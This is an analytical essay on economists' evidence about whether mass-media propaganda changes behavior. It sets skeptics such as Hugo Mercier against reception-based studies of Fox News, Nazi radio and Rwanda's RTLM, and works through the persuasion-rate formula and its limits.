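# Did mass media propaganda change history? Economists' evidence and the skeptics

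## The skeptics' claim and how economists measure persuasion

Propaganda is communication that a government, party or movement directs at a large public in order to change what people think or do. In the twentieth century, newspapers, film, radio and television spread it further than any earlier ruler could have, and popular histories say it played a large part in the rise of the Nazis, the Rwandan genocide and the long survival of many dictatorships. People have long disagreed about whether propaganda is that powerful. In *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010) trace the dispute to the 1920s, when the journalist Walter Lippmann thought citizens were easy to manipulate and other writers defended even self-interested messages as useful information.

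Research in the 1940s and 1950s suggested that mass media had only weak effects on people's views, and this "minimal effects" position remained the consensus for decades. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Bernard Berelson followed American voters through presidential campaigns and found that, after months of political messages, most were surer of the views they had begun with. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) add, in the working-paper version of their survey, that very few of these voters changed party, and that those who saw more of the campaign were, if anything, less likely to do so.

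"Propaganda works" can mean that broadcasts tipped a close contest, mobilized people already inclined to act, frightened people, helped them coordinate, or lastingly changed their convictions. Evidence for one of these effects is often poor evidence for the others.

### Mercier's case against gullibility

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the fullest modern case for the skeptical view in the article *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). His argument starts from evolution. Speakers and listeners rarely have the same interests, so listeners who believed everything they heard would often be harmed, and a species of such listeners would eventually have stopped listening. Because humans do listen to one another and benefit from it, Mercier infers that they must have ways of telling good messages from bad.

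He calls these mental checks open vigilance. People use them to weigh what they are told against what they believe and whom they trust. Some checks concern content, such as whether a claim fits what the listener already knows and whether good arguments support it. Others concern the speaker, such as whether he or she is well informed, means well, and can be held responsible for a mistake. Mercier's 2021 article *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* draws the political conclusion that people are "largely immune to mass persuasion". A message that clashes with prior belief fails unless its source has earned trust or offers good reasons.

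Mercier holds that Nazi propaganda barely affected its audience, and that flyers and automated calls have a net effect close to zero on presidential elections. He thinks people more often make the mistake of rejecting sound messages, such as those about vaccines, than of accepting false ones. False beliefs do spread, but on his account mostly because they are intuitive or because professing them serves a social purpose. Darwinian Business' blog review *Not Born Yesterday, by Hugo Mercier* (2022) reports his view that, with demagogues, the audience's state of mind matters more than the speaker's persuasive power.

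Mercier concedes that when two brands of toothpaste are practically the same, an appealing advertisement may settle the choice, at no cost to the buyer and with great profit to the seller. The anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees with him that scholars have exaggerated gullibility, but uses this concession against him, arguing that people who respond to small cues give others an opening to manipulate them. An appealing advertisement may likewise sway a voter who sees little difference between two candidates, which could greatly benefit a party that needs one more percent of the vote.

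Mercier's thesis yields testable predictions. Broadcasts should change few votes or opinions on average, and fewest among people who hold firm views or know the subject at first hand. They should have more effect on audiences whose predisposition, the attitude they held before hearing the message, already favors the broadcaster's position. They should have no effect on hostile listeners, or backfire by moving them further from that position. Large, lasting conversions of former opponents would count heavily against the thesis, but a surge of action among existing sympathizers would not.

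### Hills and transmitters as a substitute for an experiment

Researchers cannot tell whether a broadcast persuaded anyone just by comparing people who heard it with people who did not, because people choose what they hear. Viewers of a conservative channel are more likely than other people to vote for conservatives, but many of them chose the channel because they were already conservative. Lazarsfeld and Berelson had already found that most voters mainly encountered campaign messages they agreed with.

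An experimenter would assign the message at random. In Virginia in 2005, a month before an election for governor, Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan randomly gave some households a free subscription to *The Washington Post* and others one to the more conservative *Washington Times*. Researchers can't run such an experiment on the Germany of 1933, so historical work depends on natural experiments, in which chance or geography decides who gets a message.

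Broadcast signals supply many of them. Signals weaken with distance and hills block them, so of two villages equally far from a transmitter, one may receive a station clearly while the other, behind a ridge, receives nothing. The economist Benjamin Olken introduced the method in a 2009 study of television, radio and social life in Javanese villages. He used a model from broadcast engineering to predict signal strength over the actual terrain, and controlled for the strength each village would have had over flat ground. The remaining variation comes from the accident of which villages have hills in the way. A researcher can then test whether people in places with better reception behave differently, and whether they listen more. These are separate questions, because people who can pick up a station (reception) don't necessarily hear it (exposure).

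The weak point is the assumption that the hills affect behavior only through the signal. A village behind a ridge may also be poorer or further by road from the nearest town, and broadcasters put their masts where they want an audience. Researchers therefore control for altitude, distance and earlier voting. They also run placebo tests, which look for an effect where none should exist, such as in an election held before the station went on the air. If listeners tell people in villages without reception what they heard, this spillover makes the two groups more alike, and the comparison understates the effect.

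### The persuasion rate

Studies of this kind measure different actions among audiences of very different size, so their raw results are hard to compare. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan proposed a common unit in 2007, the persuasion rate: the share of people who do what a message asks, among those who received it and would not have done so anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

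T stands for the treatment group, the people given access to the message by chance or by the experimenter, and C for the control group. yT and yC are the shares of each group that take the action in question, and eT and eC are the shares that receive the message. y0 is the share that would act if there were no message.

The formula assumes that the people who act in any group are those who would have acted anyway plus a fraction f of the others whom the message reaches, so that y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Writing this equation for each group, subtracting one from the other, and solving for f gives the rate.

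In an invented example, a station can be heard in one district but hardly at all in another, and surveys show that exposure differs by 50 percentage points. Turnout at a rally is 3.5 points higher in the first district, and 30% of people would have gone anyway. Dividing 3.5 by 50 gives 7%, and dividing that by the 70% who still needed persuading gives a persuasion rate of 10%. In other words, the station reached 50 extra people in every hundred. Of those, 15 were already going, and it persuaded 3.5 of the other 35.

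A high persuasion rate can therefore produce only a small change in behavior. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point. If only a tenth of the treatment group received it, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. When exposure is low, a modest error in measuring it changes the rate greatly. Researchers who do not know y0 use yC instead, which is safe only if few people in the control group got the message or the effect is small. When exposure is unknown, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone in the treatment group got the message and nobody else did, and they treat the result as a lower bound.

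### What the 2010 review found

DellaVigna and Gentzkow call their survey selective. It covers messages sent to consumers, voters, donors and investors by someone with an interest in changing their behavior, and leaves out bribes, coercion and laboratory studies. They ask how much persuasion changes behavior, which models best describe the response, what incentives limit how much senders distort their messages, and what happens to markets and policy once senders and receivers have adjusted to each other.

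| Audience | Message | Behavior without and with it | Difference in exposure | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 17 clothing catalogs instead of 12, to infrequent buyers | 33.9% and 36.7% buy | 100% (assumed) | 4.2% |
| Voters | Canvasser at the door, New Haven, 1998 | 44.8% and 47.2% vote | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| Voters | Cards by mail, same election | 42.2% and 42.8% vote | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |
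| Voters | Free *Washington Post*, Virginia, 2005 | 56.0% and 67.2% Democratic | 94.0% | 19.5% |
| Voters | Fox News on local cable, 2000 | 56.0% and 56.4% Republican | 3.7% | 11.6% |
| Donors | Fundraiser at the door, North Carolina, 2004 | 0% and 10.8% give | 36.3% | 29.7% |
| Investors | Earnings news in the local paper | 0.017% and 0.023% trade the share | 60.0% | 0.01% |

Advertising does poorly in the survey. When the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising from market to market in the 1960s, sales rose both where it spent more and where it spent less, and the firm cut its budget. Reviews of large numbers of later experiments found that many advertisements had no detectable effect. Personal contact does much better, but the high rates for canvassers and telephone calls measure whether people vote, not whom they vote for. DellaVigna and Gentzkow themselves are struck by how easily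 the decision to vote can be changed. In the 2009 version of their survey, they caution that many of these results come from local elections, where voters care less.

Persuasion rates make the results for partisan media easier to compare. *Washington Post* subscriptions shifted the reported vote by 11.2 points, 28 times the 0.4-point shift from Fox News. But after accounting for exposure, the rates in the main media studies lie between 6% and 20%. By contrast, American newspapers that entered a county between 1868 and 1928 raised turnout, but partisan ones had no significant effect on the Republican share of the vote. DellaVigna and Gentzkow suggest that readers discounted papers that openly declared their party, as we would expect if people exercise open vigilance.

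On senders, they find that the political slant of American newspapers mostly follows what readers want. In a study of 420 papers, two with the same owner were no more alike politically than two picked at random. Agreement between a medium and its audience is therefore weak evidence of the medium's power. Ownership did matter in Italian television, where Silvio Berlusconi's channels gave the prime minister more airtime when Berlusconi's own coalition governed.

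Media can also influence history through policy without changing anyone's views, because politicians respond to what they expect the public to notice. During the New Deal, American localities with radio reception received more federal money, plausibly because informed voters give politicians a reason to serve them. News coverage of a foreign disaster also makes the United States about 16% more likely, on average, to send aid.

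### Learning something, or being moved without learning

The dispute with Mercier is as much about how persuasion works as how often it works. In what DellaVigna and Gentzkow call belief-based models, a message changes behavior because the receiver learns something, or thinks they have. In preference-based models, it changes behavior directly, through emotion, social pressure or the appeal of the message itself.

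Belief-based models predict that messages have the largest effect on people who are unsure, and the data support this. When a new yogurt came on the market, one extra commercial a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never bought it. On households that had, the effect of the commercial was a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. These models also predict that people take the source of a message into account. *The Denver Post*'s surprising endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 had a persuasion rate of 6.5%, compared with 2.0% for the predictable endorsement in *The New York Times*.

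So far this is close to Mercier's view, but vigilance seems to vary a good deal with experience. Stock analysts whose banks do business with a company recommend its shares too favorably. Large institutional investors ignore their advice to buy, while small investors follow it. In one laboratory study, people estimated the number of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. When the advisers earned more for high guesses, and everyone knew it, the estimates were 28% higher.

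Other findings fit preference-based models better. A South African lender's letters attracted more borrowers when they included a photograph of an attractive woman, and the effect was about as large as that of cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points. When charity collectors announced their visit a day ahead, the share of households at home fell by 10 to 25%. People would have no reason to avoid the collectors if the visit only gave them information, so some of those who give at the door are evidently yielding to pressure without changing their beliefs about the charity. This distinction matters for propaganda because people who act under pressure may stop when the pressure ends.

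### A large rate and a small change: Fox News

DellaVigna and Kaplan's study of Fox News is the best-known application of the rate. Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies added the new conservative channel in some American towns but not others. Which towns got it looks close to random after controlling for the characteristics of the towns and their cable systems. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by about half a percentage point more in towns with the channel than in towns without it.

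The table above shows how that turns into a rate of 11.6%. Cable carriage raised the audience by only 3.7 percentage points, so in a town that got the channel, about 37 of every thousand people watched who otherwise would not have. Converting one in nine of them yields about four people. The formula alone would give nearly 25%, but DellaVigna and Gentzkow use a version modified for vote shares, which allows for viewers who would not otherwise have voted as well as those who switch party. Including these non-voters lowers the rate because it raises the number of people who could still be persuaded.

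Both sides can cite this result. Roughly eight in nine persuadable viewers were not persuaded, after up to four years of broadcasts. But George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes, and a shift of half a percentage point is far larger than that margin. The Fox News result is good evidence that slanted media can tip an election, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone's convictions changed permanently.

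### What the rate assumes

In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018), the econometricians Sung Jae Jun and Sokbae Lee examine when the usual formula measures persuasion correctly. They argue that it should measure the share of people who would act with the message, among all those who would not act without it. But the formula mixes two populations. Its first part estimates the effect on people who watch only because the channel has become available, while its second part divides by the unpersuaded share of everybody. The two populations are comparable if availability fully determines who watches, or if the decision to watch is unrelated to how persuadable a person is. Neither condition is likely to hold for a political channel. Interpreting the result as causal also requires that availability is as good as random, that it doesn't deter anyone from watching, and that the message doesn't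 dissuade anyone who would otherwise have acted.

Jun and Lee use the Virginia newspaper experiment to show how badly this can go wrong. When they measure exposure by regular newspaper reading, they get a persuasion rate of 110%, which is impossible. The data support a rate between 7% and 63% for the whole population, and about 81% for people who read a newspaper only because of the free subscription. Jun and Lee also recompute the review's turnout results as lower bounds, so the true rates may be higher. The New Haven canvassers' 15.6% becomes at least 4.3%, and the 12.9% for a county's first newspaper becomes at least 3.2%.

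In the first draft of the paper, Jun and Lee (January 2018) also reanalyzed the Fox News data. For the population as a whole, the persuasion rate could be anything from about 1% to 99%. For people who would watch if and only if their cable company carried the channel, it is at least 12% if towns are compared within the same congressional district, and at least 37% if they are compared within the same county. The original finding of a sizable effect therefore holds for this group, but hardly anything can be concluded about the rest of the country. Signal strength can be more informative than whether a cable company carried a channel, because it varies by degrees, and as it increases, less willing listeners gradually join the more willing ones. Researchers still need to know who listened and how those same people acted, which archives rarely show.

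### Campaign experiments and later work

The results most favorable to Mercier come from election campaigns. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. They found exceptions when campaigns took unusual trouble to find persuadable voters and when they reached people long before the vote, though the effects of early contact faded. Similarly, in an earlier experiment, a candidate for governor of Texas let researchers randomize the timing of his television advertisements, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe the gains in his favorability as strong but short-lived.

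Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reached a similar conclusion in 2020 from 59 experiments on advertisements, most of them from the 2016 presidential campaign. The average advertisement moved a candidate's favorability by about a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The effects were similarly small regardless of who sent the advertisement or who saw it. This fits Mercier's view less well, since he would expect a candidate's opponents to resist much more than supporters.

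These experiments do not contradict the Fox News study, because they test a different kind of exposure. An American voter in the last weeks of a campaign knows the parties, has heard the other side, and sees an advertisement for half a minute. People watch a news channel for years and take what it says for news. Radio under a government that has silenced its rivals differs even more from a campaign advertisement, so it would be rash to infer from these experiments that such radio has no effect.

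Recent work has mostly focused on the measure itself. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, a paper they revised in August 2026, distinguish two questions that the word "persuaded" conflates. The familiar forward rate is the share of the unpersuaded whom a message moves. The backward rate is the share of people who received the message and acted who would not have acted without it. In the invented case above, 30 of every hundred listeners would have gone to the rally anyway and seven more went because of the broadcast. The forward rate is seven in 70, or 10%, but the backward rate is seven in 37, or 19%. A historian who wants to know how much of a pogrom or an electoral landslide to attribute to the radio needs the backward rate.

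Both calculations again require assuming that the message pushes nobody in the opposite direction. If it does push some people that way, the calculation captures only the net movement and gives a lower bound on the rate. Jun and Lee's paper on televised debates, *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025), cites a 2024 extension that sets limits on the rate without this assumption.

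New estimates still depend heavily on guesses about exposure. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of how politicians use blame and credit, estimates that blame messages had a persuasion rate for political donations of 0.94% if they reached everyone and about 9.45% if they reached a tenth of the public. Both figures are based on the same change in donations.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow themselves pointed out the largest gaps in the 2010 evidence on the historical question. Only four of the 15 studies in their table looked at effects over a year or more. Virtually all the studies came from democracies, and the one that came closest to covering an authoritarian state was about independent television in Russia's 1999 election. Researchers have since applied the method based on reception to German radio and Rwandan hate radio, the cases that made people fear propaganda.

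## Radio and the rise of the Nazis

In August 1933 Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi minister of propaganda, told visitors to a radio exhibition in Berlin that his party could not have taken power without the radio. Historians disagree about whether to believe him. Clemens Zimmermann argued in 2006 that Goebbels's boasts about his own propaganda had misled later historians into thinking it worked. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) was the first systematic test, and it used differences in radio reception.

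### A broadcaster that changed sides

German radio began in 1923 and 1924, when the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters. A 1926 regulation banned political content, and the stations did not cover the campaign for the May 1928 election. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organized a referendum against paying the reparations required by the Treaty of Versailles. The government campaigned against the referendum on the radio, and from then on stations aired more and more political news and speeches, slanted in favor of whichever government was in power.

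On January 30, 1933, President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, which gave him control of the radio stations. Nazi politicians had spoken on the radio only four times in the previous ten years, and Hitler had never done so. In the five weeks after his appointment, he spoke 16 times.

| Election | Political speakers on the radio during the campaign | Slant code | Nazi vote |
|---|---|---|---|
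| May 1928 | None | 0 | 2.6% |
| September 1930 | All major parties except Nazis and Communists | −1 | 18.2% |
| July 1932 | Government 16 times, Nazis 3 times | −1 | 37.3% |
| November 1932 | Government 17 times, Nazis never | −1 | 33.1% |
| March 1933 | Nazis 28 times, their coalition partner 12 times | +1 | 43.9% |

The code for the broadcasts' slant records only its direction, because the surviving program data are too crude to measure its strength. It also treats the years from 1929 to 1932 alike, although Chancellor Franz von Papen was courting the Nazis in the summer of 1932 and campaigning against them by the autumn.

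### Comparing districts

Adena and colleagues predicted the strength of the radio signal in each of about 950 districts at each election, using the position and power of the transmitters and the intervening terrain. They measured exposure by radio subscriptions, which cost two marks a month, about as much as a newspaper subscription. District subscription figures survive only for April 1931, 1932 and 1933. In these figures, subscriptions follow an S-shaped curve as the signal strengthens, rising only between the point where radio becomes listenable and the point where reception is already good. The researchers used this curve to convert signal strength into a predicted subscription rate for every district and election.

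Their main equation, slightly simplified, is

vote(i,t) = β × slant(t) × exposure(i,t) + controls + district effect(i) + election effect(t)

Here i is the district and t is the election. The district effect controls for whatever stayed the same in a district over these five years, such as its religion or long-standing politics, and the election effect controls for the national swing. If β is positive, radio helped the Nazis when it favored them and hurt them when it opposed them.

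Hills alone created enough variation in reception for Olken's study of Java, but much of Germany is too flat for that, so this study also relies on distance from the transmitters. Broadcasters had deliberately put these in or near big cities, so the researchers control for population, altitude and distance to the nearest large city, as well as for occupation, unemployment, religion and votes in 1924. When they compare districts at a single election, they compare only those in the same electoral region, of which Germany had 35.

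The placebo tests are reassuring. Reception had no effect on the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. In 120 tests on the results of elections from 1920 to 1928, four estimates were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly six expected by chance.

The most persuasive check uses one year's signal strength for every election. Whichever year the researchers use, places with better reception show slower growth in Nazi support in 1930 and faster growth in March 1933. A hidden difference between places could explain this only if its effect reversed when broadcasts switched from opposing the Nazis to supporting them. Catching up could produce such a reversal, since a district that had resisted the Nazis in 1930 had more voters left for them to win in 1933. But the Nazis also did worse where the signal improved between 1930 and late 1932, while broadcasts still opposed them.

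### The effect on votes

Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio in the 1930 campaign, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote instead of 18.2%, close behind the Social Democrats, who won 24.5%. Radio also reduced support for the 1929 referendum. In the four estimates for the 1932 presidential election, radio helped Hindenburg and hurt Hitler, but only one estimate is statistically significant.

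"Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany" estimates that the Nazis would have won 41.0% of the vote in March 1933, instead of 43.9%, if the radio had been switched off in January. Each percentage point in the predicted radio subscription rate added 0.128 points to the Nazi gain since November 1932, and the average predicted rate was 22.83%. Multiplying the two gives 2.9 points, about a quarter of what the party gained in those four months.

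This figure is much less certain than the one for 1930. The coefficient of 0.128 has a standard error of about 0.07, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at the conventional 5%. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on the vote runs from slightly below zero to about six percentage points. An estimate that uses plain signal strength is significant at the 5% level. Nazi radio seems likely to have won votes in March 1933, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

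The 2.9 points may overstate the effect of Nazi radio compared with no radio at all. Between November and March, broadcasts went from anti-Nazi to pro-Nazi, which is two steps on the study's scale, while switching radio off would have been one. If the two slants were equally strong, as the coding assumes, having no radio instead of Nazi radio would have lowered the party's vote share by only about 1.5 points. The full 2.9 applies if the earlier anti-Nazi broadcasts would have kept influencing voters after radio was switched off.

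The persuasion rates are 36.8% for the 1930 message against voting for extremists and 9.8% for the 1933 Nazi message. Both assume that four voters listened to each subscribed radio. If only two did, the rates would be roughly twice as high. The gap between the rates is smaller than it looks, because it is easier to talk people out of voting for a party than into it. People who stay home count as successes in the first case. The Nazi campaign was also short and mainly targeted poor workers, who seldom owned a radio.

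The direction of radio's effect is better established than its size, because some of the estimates are too large to take literally. Adena and colleagues use changes in signal strength to isolate the effect of radio subscriptions between 1930 and 1932, and find that one more subscription per hundred households lowered the Nazi vote by 2.1 percentage points. If each household had two voters, every new radio took about four votes from the party. That is as many as the number of people assumed to be listening to it, most of whom would not have voted Nazi anyway.

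### Party members, letters and deportations

Elections under the dictatorship no longer showed what people thought, so Adena and colleagues look at other behavior. In 1932, radio reception had no clear connection with how many people joined the Nazi party, but between February and May 1933, more people joined where reception was better. They attribute 58% of these new members to radio, but their own estimate implies a smaller share, because it is that radio made the number of new members about 58% higher than it would otherwise have been. That means 58 of every 158 new members, or 37%, joined because of radio, which is still a large effect. However, some may have joined to help their careers rather than because the broadcasts persuaded them, since the radio made it clear who was now in charge.

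For later years, the researchers compared about 1,400 towns on three signs of anti-Semitism: the number of Jews deported before 1942, readers' letters to the anti-Semitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938, and attacks on synagogues in the pogrom of November 1938. An increase of one standard deviation in signal strength was associated with 21% more deportations, from an average of 11.7 people per town, and 22% more letters, from an average of 1.76. Signal strength had no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues, perhaps because party officials organized them and few ordinary Germans took part.

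The argument for counting deportations is that most Gestapo investigations of Jews began with a denunciation by a neighbor. But the mass transports from Germany started in October 1941 on orders from Berlin, so the count probably includes people whom no neighbor had denounced. The letters better measure what ordinary people were willing to do. But it is hard to say which broadcasts influenced the writers, because anti-Semitic content on the radio was prominent in September 1935, when the regime announced new anti-Jewish laws, then mostly receded until November 1938.

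Nobody has figures on radio ownership in individual towns for this period, so these are effects of radio reception rather than ownership. Exposure was rising. Goebbels had ordered the mass production of a cheap receiver, and the share of households with a radio rose from a third in 1934 to 65% in 1938.

### Predisposition and backfire

The effect varied widely between towns. To measure predisposition to anti-Semitism, Adena and colleagues used data from the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth on which towns attacked their Jews during the Black Death, around 1349. Voigtländer and Voth had found that these towns were also more anti-Semitic in the twentieth century. The comparison is only meaningful among towns that had a Jewish settlement at the time, which leaves about 300.

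In towns with a Jewish settlement but no pogrom, Nazi radio backfired. A signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28% fewer deportations and 45% fewer letters. In towns with a pogrom, the effect of radio seems to have been slightly below the average for all towns, not 2.6 to 3.8 times larger, as the researchers write. They compare the average effect with the difference between the two groups of towns, which includes the negative effect in towns without a pogrom. In the working-paper tables, the coefficient for deportations is −0.035 in towns without a pogrom and 0.049 higher in towns with one. The effect in pogrom towns is therefore 0.014, compared with an average of 0.019. The same calculation for letters gives 0.017, and the average is again 0.019.

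Radio also had larger effects in towns that were predisposed by measures other than past pogroms. Where the extreme right had done one standard deviation better than average in 1924, the effect of radio on deportations was 2.1 times as large as in a typical town, and the effect on letters was 1.8 times as large. The effects were also about twice as large where land ownership had been unusually unequal in 1895. The researchers see inequality as a sign of anxiety in hard times, which would make people easier to persuade. They typically find no effect of radio in the quarter of towns with the lowest values on these two measures.

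Backfire is evidence about how propaganda works. Nazi radio might have changed people's minds about Jews, or those who already hated Jews might only have learned from it that they could now act without fear of punishment. Adena and colleagues argue that such a signal could not have made anyone less hostile, so at least part of the effect must have come from people believing or rejecting what they heard. The logic is sound, but the evidence for backfire comes from the towns without a pogrom, which are only part of a sample of 300. The negative result for deportations is significant only at the 10% level, while the one for letters is much firmer.

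Modern experiments give some reason to doubt that persuasion backfires. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that persuasive information moves people of all kinds in the same direction and by about the same amount. One experiment used about a thousand Americans recruited online and a separate group of policy professionals. Some in each group read a newspaper article by a Republican senator in favor of a flat tax, and the others did not. Democrats were far more opposed to the tax than Republicans at the start, but the article moved both toward it by similar amounts, between half a point and a full point on a seven-point scale. None of the experiments in the book produced a backfire. A typical effect is about five percentage points, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days.

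These results can be partly reconciled with the German ones because Coppock measures opinions, while the German data record actions. Suppose that radio made everyone slightly more hostile to Jews. That small change would produce many letters to *Der Stürmer* in a town where many people were already close to writing one, but hardly any in a tolerant town. Parallel changes in opinion can therefore explain why radio had more effect on predisposed audiences, but not why it had the opposite effect on others.

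Coppock does allow for one way a message can backfire. His claim covers information but not what he calls group cues, where people turn against an idea because of who supports it. Nazi broadcasts were full of such cues. An opponent of the regime who heard its attacks on Jews might well have concluded that Jews deserved protection. Mercier would expect a similar reaction from listeners who distrust the speaker.

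### How the Nazis rose without the radio

The timing alone disproves the strongest version of Goebbels's claim. The Nazi vote grew from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, while radio was working against the party and, if anything, delaying Hitler's rise. Hitler then became chancellor through negotiations between Hindenburg and Papen, after an election in which his party had lost ground. He gained control of the radio because he was chancellor.

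The party had other propaganda, above all Hitler's speeches. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, counted 455 public appearances between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted a ban on his speaking, and March 1933, and estimated the total audience at 4.5 million or more. Because Hitler chose where to speak, they first estimated how likely he was to visit each area, using factors such as the size of its electorate, its distance from an airfield and the expected level of Nazi support. They then matched places he visited with similar places he did not, and compared how the Nazi vote changed. They left neighboring areas out of the comparison group because people there might have attended or heard about the speech.

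They conclude that Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect on the Nazi vote. The exception was the second round of the presidential election in April 1932, which followed a very short campaign with no public appearances by Hindenburg. IFLScience's *Hitler's Inflammatory Campaign Speeches Weren't the Deciding Factor in Nazi Party Rise* puts the gain at one to two percentage points in the areas where Hitler held rallies, and he lost the election by 16 points.

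This is strong support for Mercier, who holds that Nazi propaganda barely affected its audience. Few politicians have had Hitler's reputation as a speaker, and American campaign research had mostly studied evenly matched contests. But the method can detect only the local effect of a visit. If newspapers carried a speech across the country and it won votes equally everywhere, comparing visited and unvisited areas would show no effect.

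Later work on a smaller scale found larger effects. *Going Viral* (2025), a study of Nazi marches through Hamburg, used detailed voting data to show that the marches raised average support for the party. They also polarized the city, with some areas turning away from the Nazis afterward. Unlike a broadcast, a march shows local people how many of their neighbors already belong to the party, and it can also frighten them.

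### March 1933 and the Enabling Act

Radio could have changed the outcome most easily in March 1933, when the result was close. The Nazis won 43.9% of the vote and their coalition partner, the German National People's Party, won 8.0%, giving the government about 52%. Subtracting the 2.9 points attributed to radio leaves the government with 49% and no majority, but subtracting the smaller estimate of 1.5 points still leaves it with one.

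Losing the majority probably would not have stopped Hitler. German chancellors had governed without one since 1930, using the president's emergency decrees. By election day the Reichstag Fire Decree had already suspended most civil liberties, and the police had arrested the Communist leaders. The legal basis of the dictatorship was the Enabling Act of March 23, which let the government make laws without parliament. Because the act changed the constitution, it needed the votes of two-thirds of the deputies present rather than a simple majority.

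The Enabling Act passed by 444 votes to 94. None of the 81 Communist deputies could take part, because they were under arrest or in hiding, and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats were also absent. Storm troopers filled the building. The coalition's 340 seats made up only 63% of those voting, short of the two-thirds required, so it needed the Catholic Centre Party, whose deputies agreed after Hitler promised to respect the rights of the Church.

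If the Nazis had lost 2.9 percentage points, they would have had about 19 fewer seats. Even if all 19 had gone to opponents who were free to vote, the act would still have passed with 79%. Radio could have decided whether the act passed only if every elected deputy had voted. In that case, the loss of 19 seats would have left the act with 425 of 647 votes, or 65.7%, just short of two-thirds.

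## Hate radio and the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, along with many Hutu who opposed the killing. Popular accounts put much of the blame on one radio station, Radio-Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM). In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills to estimate that about one participant in ten took part because of the station.

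Hutu hardliners launched RTLM in July 1993, during a civil war between the Hutu-led government and a rebel army of mostly Tutsi refugees. It quickly became the most popular station in the country. Its presenters called Tutsi "cockroaches" and accused Tutsi civilians of conspiring with the rebels. On April 6, 1994, someone shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane. Within days extremists had seized the government, and RTLM was in effect broadcasting on the government's behalf. Its presenters called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that nobody would punish the killers. In 2003 an international tribunal found RTLM's founders guilty of instigating genocide.

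### Comparing villages in the same commune

RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the northwest and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. Yanagizawa-Drott used an engineering model, much as Olken had in Java, to predict whether an ordinary receiver could pick up the station in each 90-by-90-meter square. He measured a village's reception as the share of its area with a good enough signal, which averaged 18.5%.

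The station's founders probably put the transmitters where they expected sympathetic listeners, since one of them, on Mount Muhe, was in the hardliners' political base. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore compares each of his 1,065 villages only with others in the same commune, the next administrative level up, and controls for altitude, ruggedness and distance to the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception come mostly from hills that block the signal. Within communes, villages with better reception did not differ detectably in population or in distance from roads, towns and the border.

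He measures participation by prosecutions in the gacaca courts, local courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to deal with hundreds of thousands of suspects. These courts prosecuted about 77,000 people as organizers, leaders or militia members, which he calls militia violence, and about 432,000 civilians outside any armed group, which he calls individual violence. His main equation is

log(prosecutions(i)) = β × reception(i) + controls(i) + commune effect

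where i is the village. The estimates of β for all violence are close to 0.5, which means that a village with full reception had 62 to 69% more prosecutions than one with none. Few villages were near full reception, so a more realistic comparison is an increase of one standard deviation, or 22.5% of a village's area. That raised prosecutions by 12 to 13%. The increase was 13 to 14% for militia violence and 10 to 11% for individual violence, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

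### Spillovers and the count of 51,000

Militia violence also rose when neighboring villages could hear RTLM. Prosecutions for militia violence were about 48% higher where reception among people living within 10 kilometers was one standard deviation better. Reception between 10 and 20 kilometers away made no difference. The spillover was much larger than the direct effect because about 20 times as many people lived within 10 kilometers as in the village itself. Per person reached, reception in the surrounding area had about a fifth of the effect of reception in the village.

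Yanagizawa-Drott found no statistically significant spillover for individual violence, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fairly large one.

To get national totals, he set reception to zero in every village, used his equations to predict the number of prosecutions, and scaled up the result to cover villages missing from his data. He did this 500 times, each time drawing the coefficients at random from the range that their standard errors imply.

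| | People prosecuted | Estimate without RTLM | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence, direct effect only | 77,269 | 71,311 | 5,958 | 7.7% |
| Militia violence, with spillovers | 77,269 | 54,841 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
| Individual violence | 432,557 | 404,240 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
| Total, with spillovers | 509,826 | 459,111 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

Spillovers thus account for about 16,000 of the militia members attributed to RTLM, and the direct effect for about 6,000. The total of 51,000 people is very uncertain. The simulated totals have a standard deviation of about 21,000, which implies a 95% range of roughly 9,000 to 93,000 people, or 2% to 18% of everyone prosecuted. The range for individual violence alone just includes zero.

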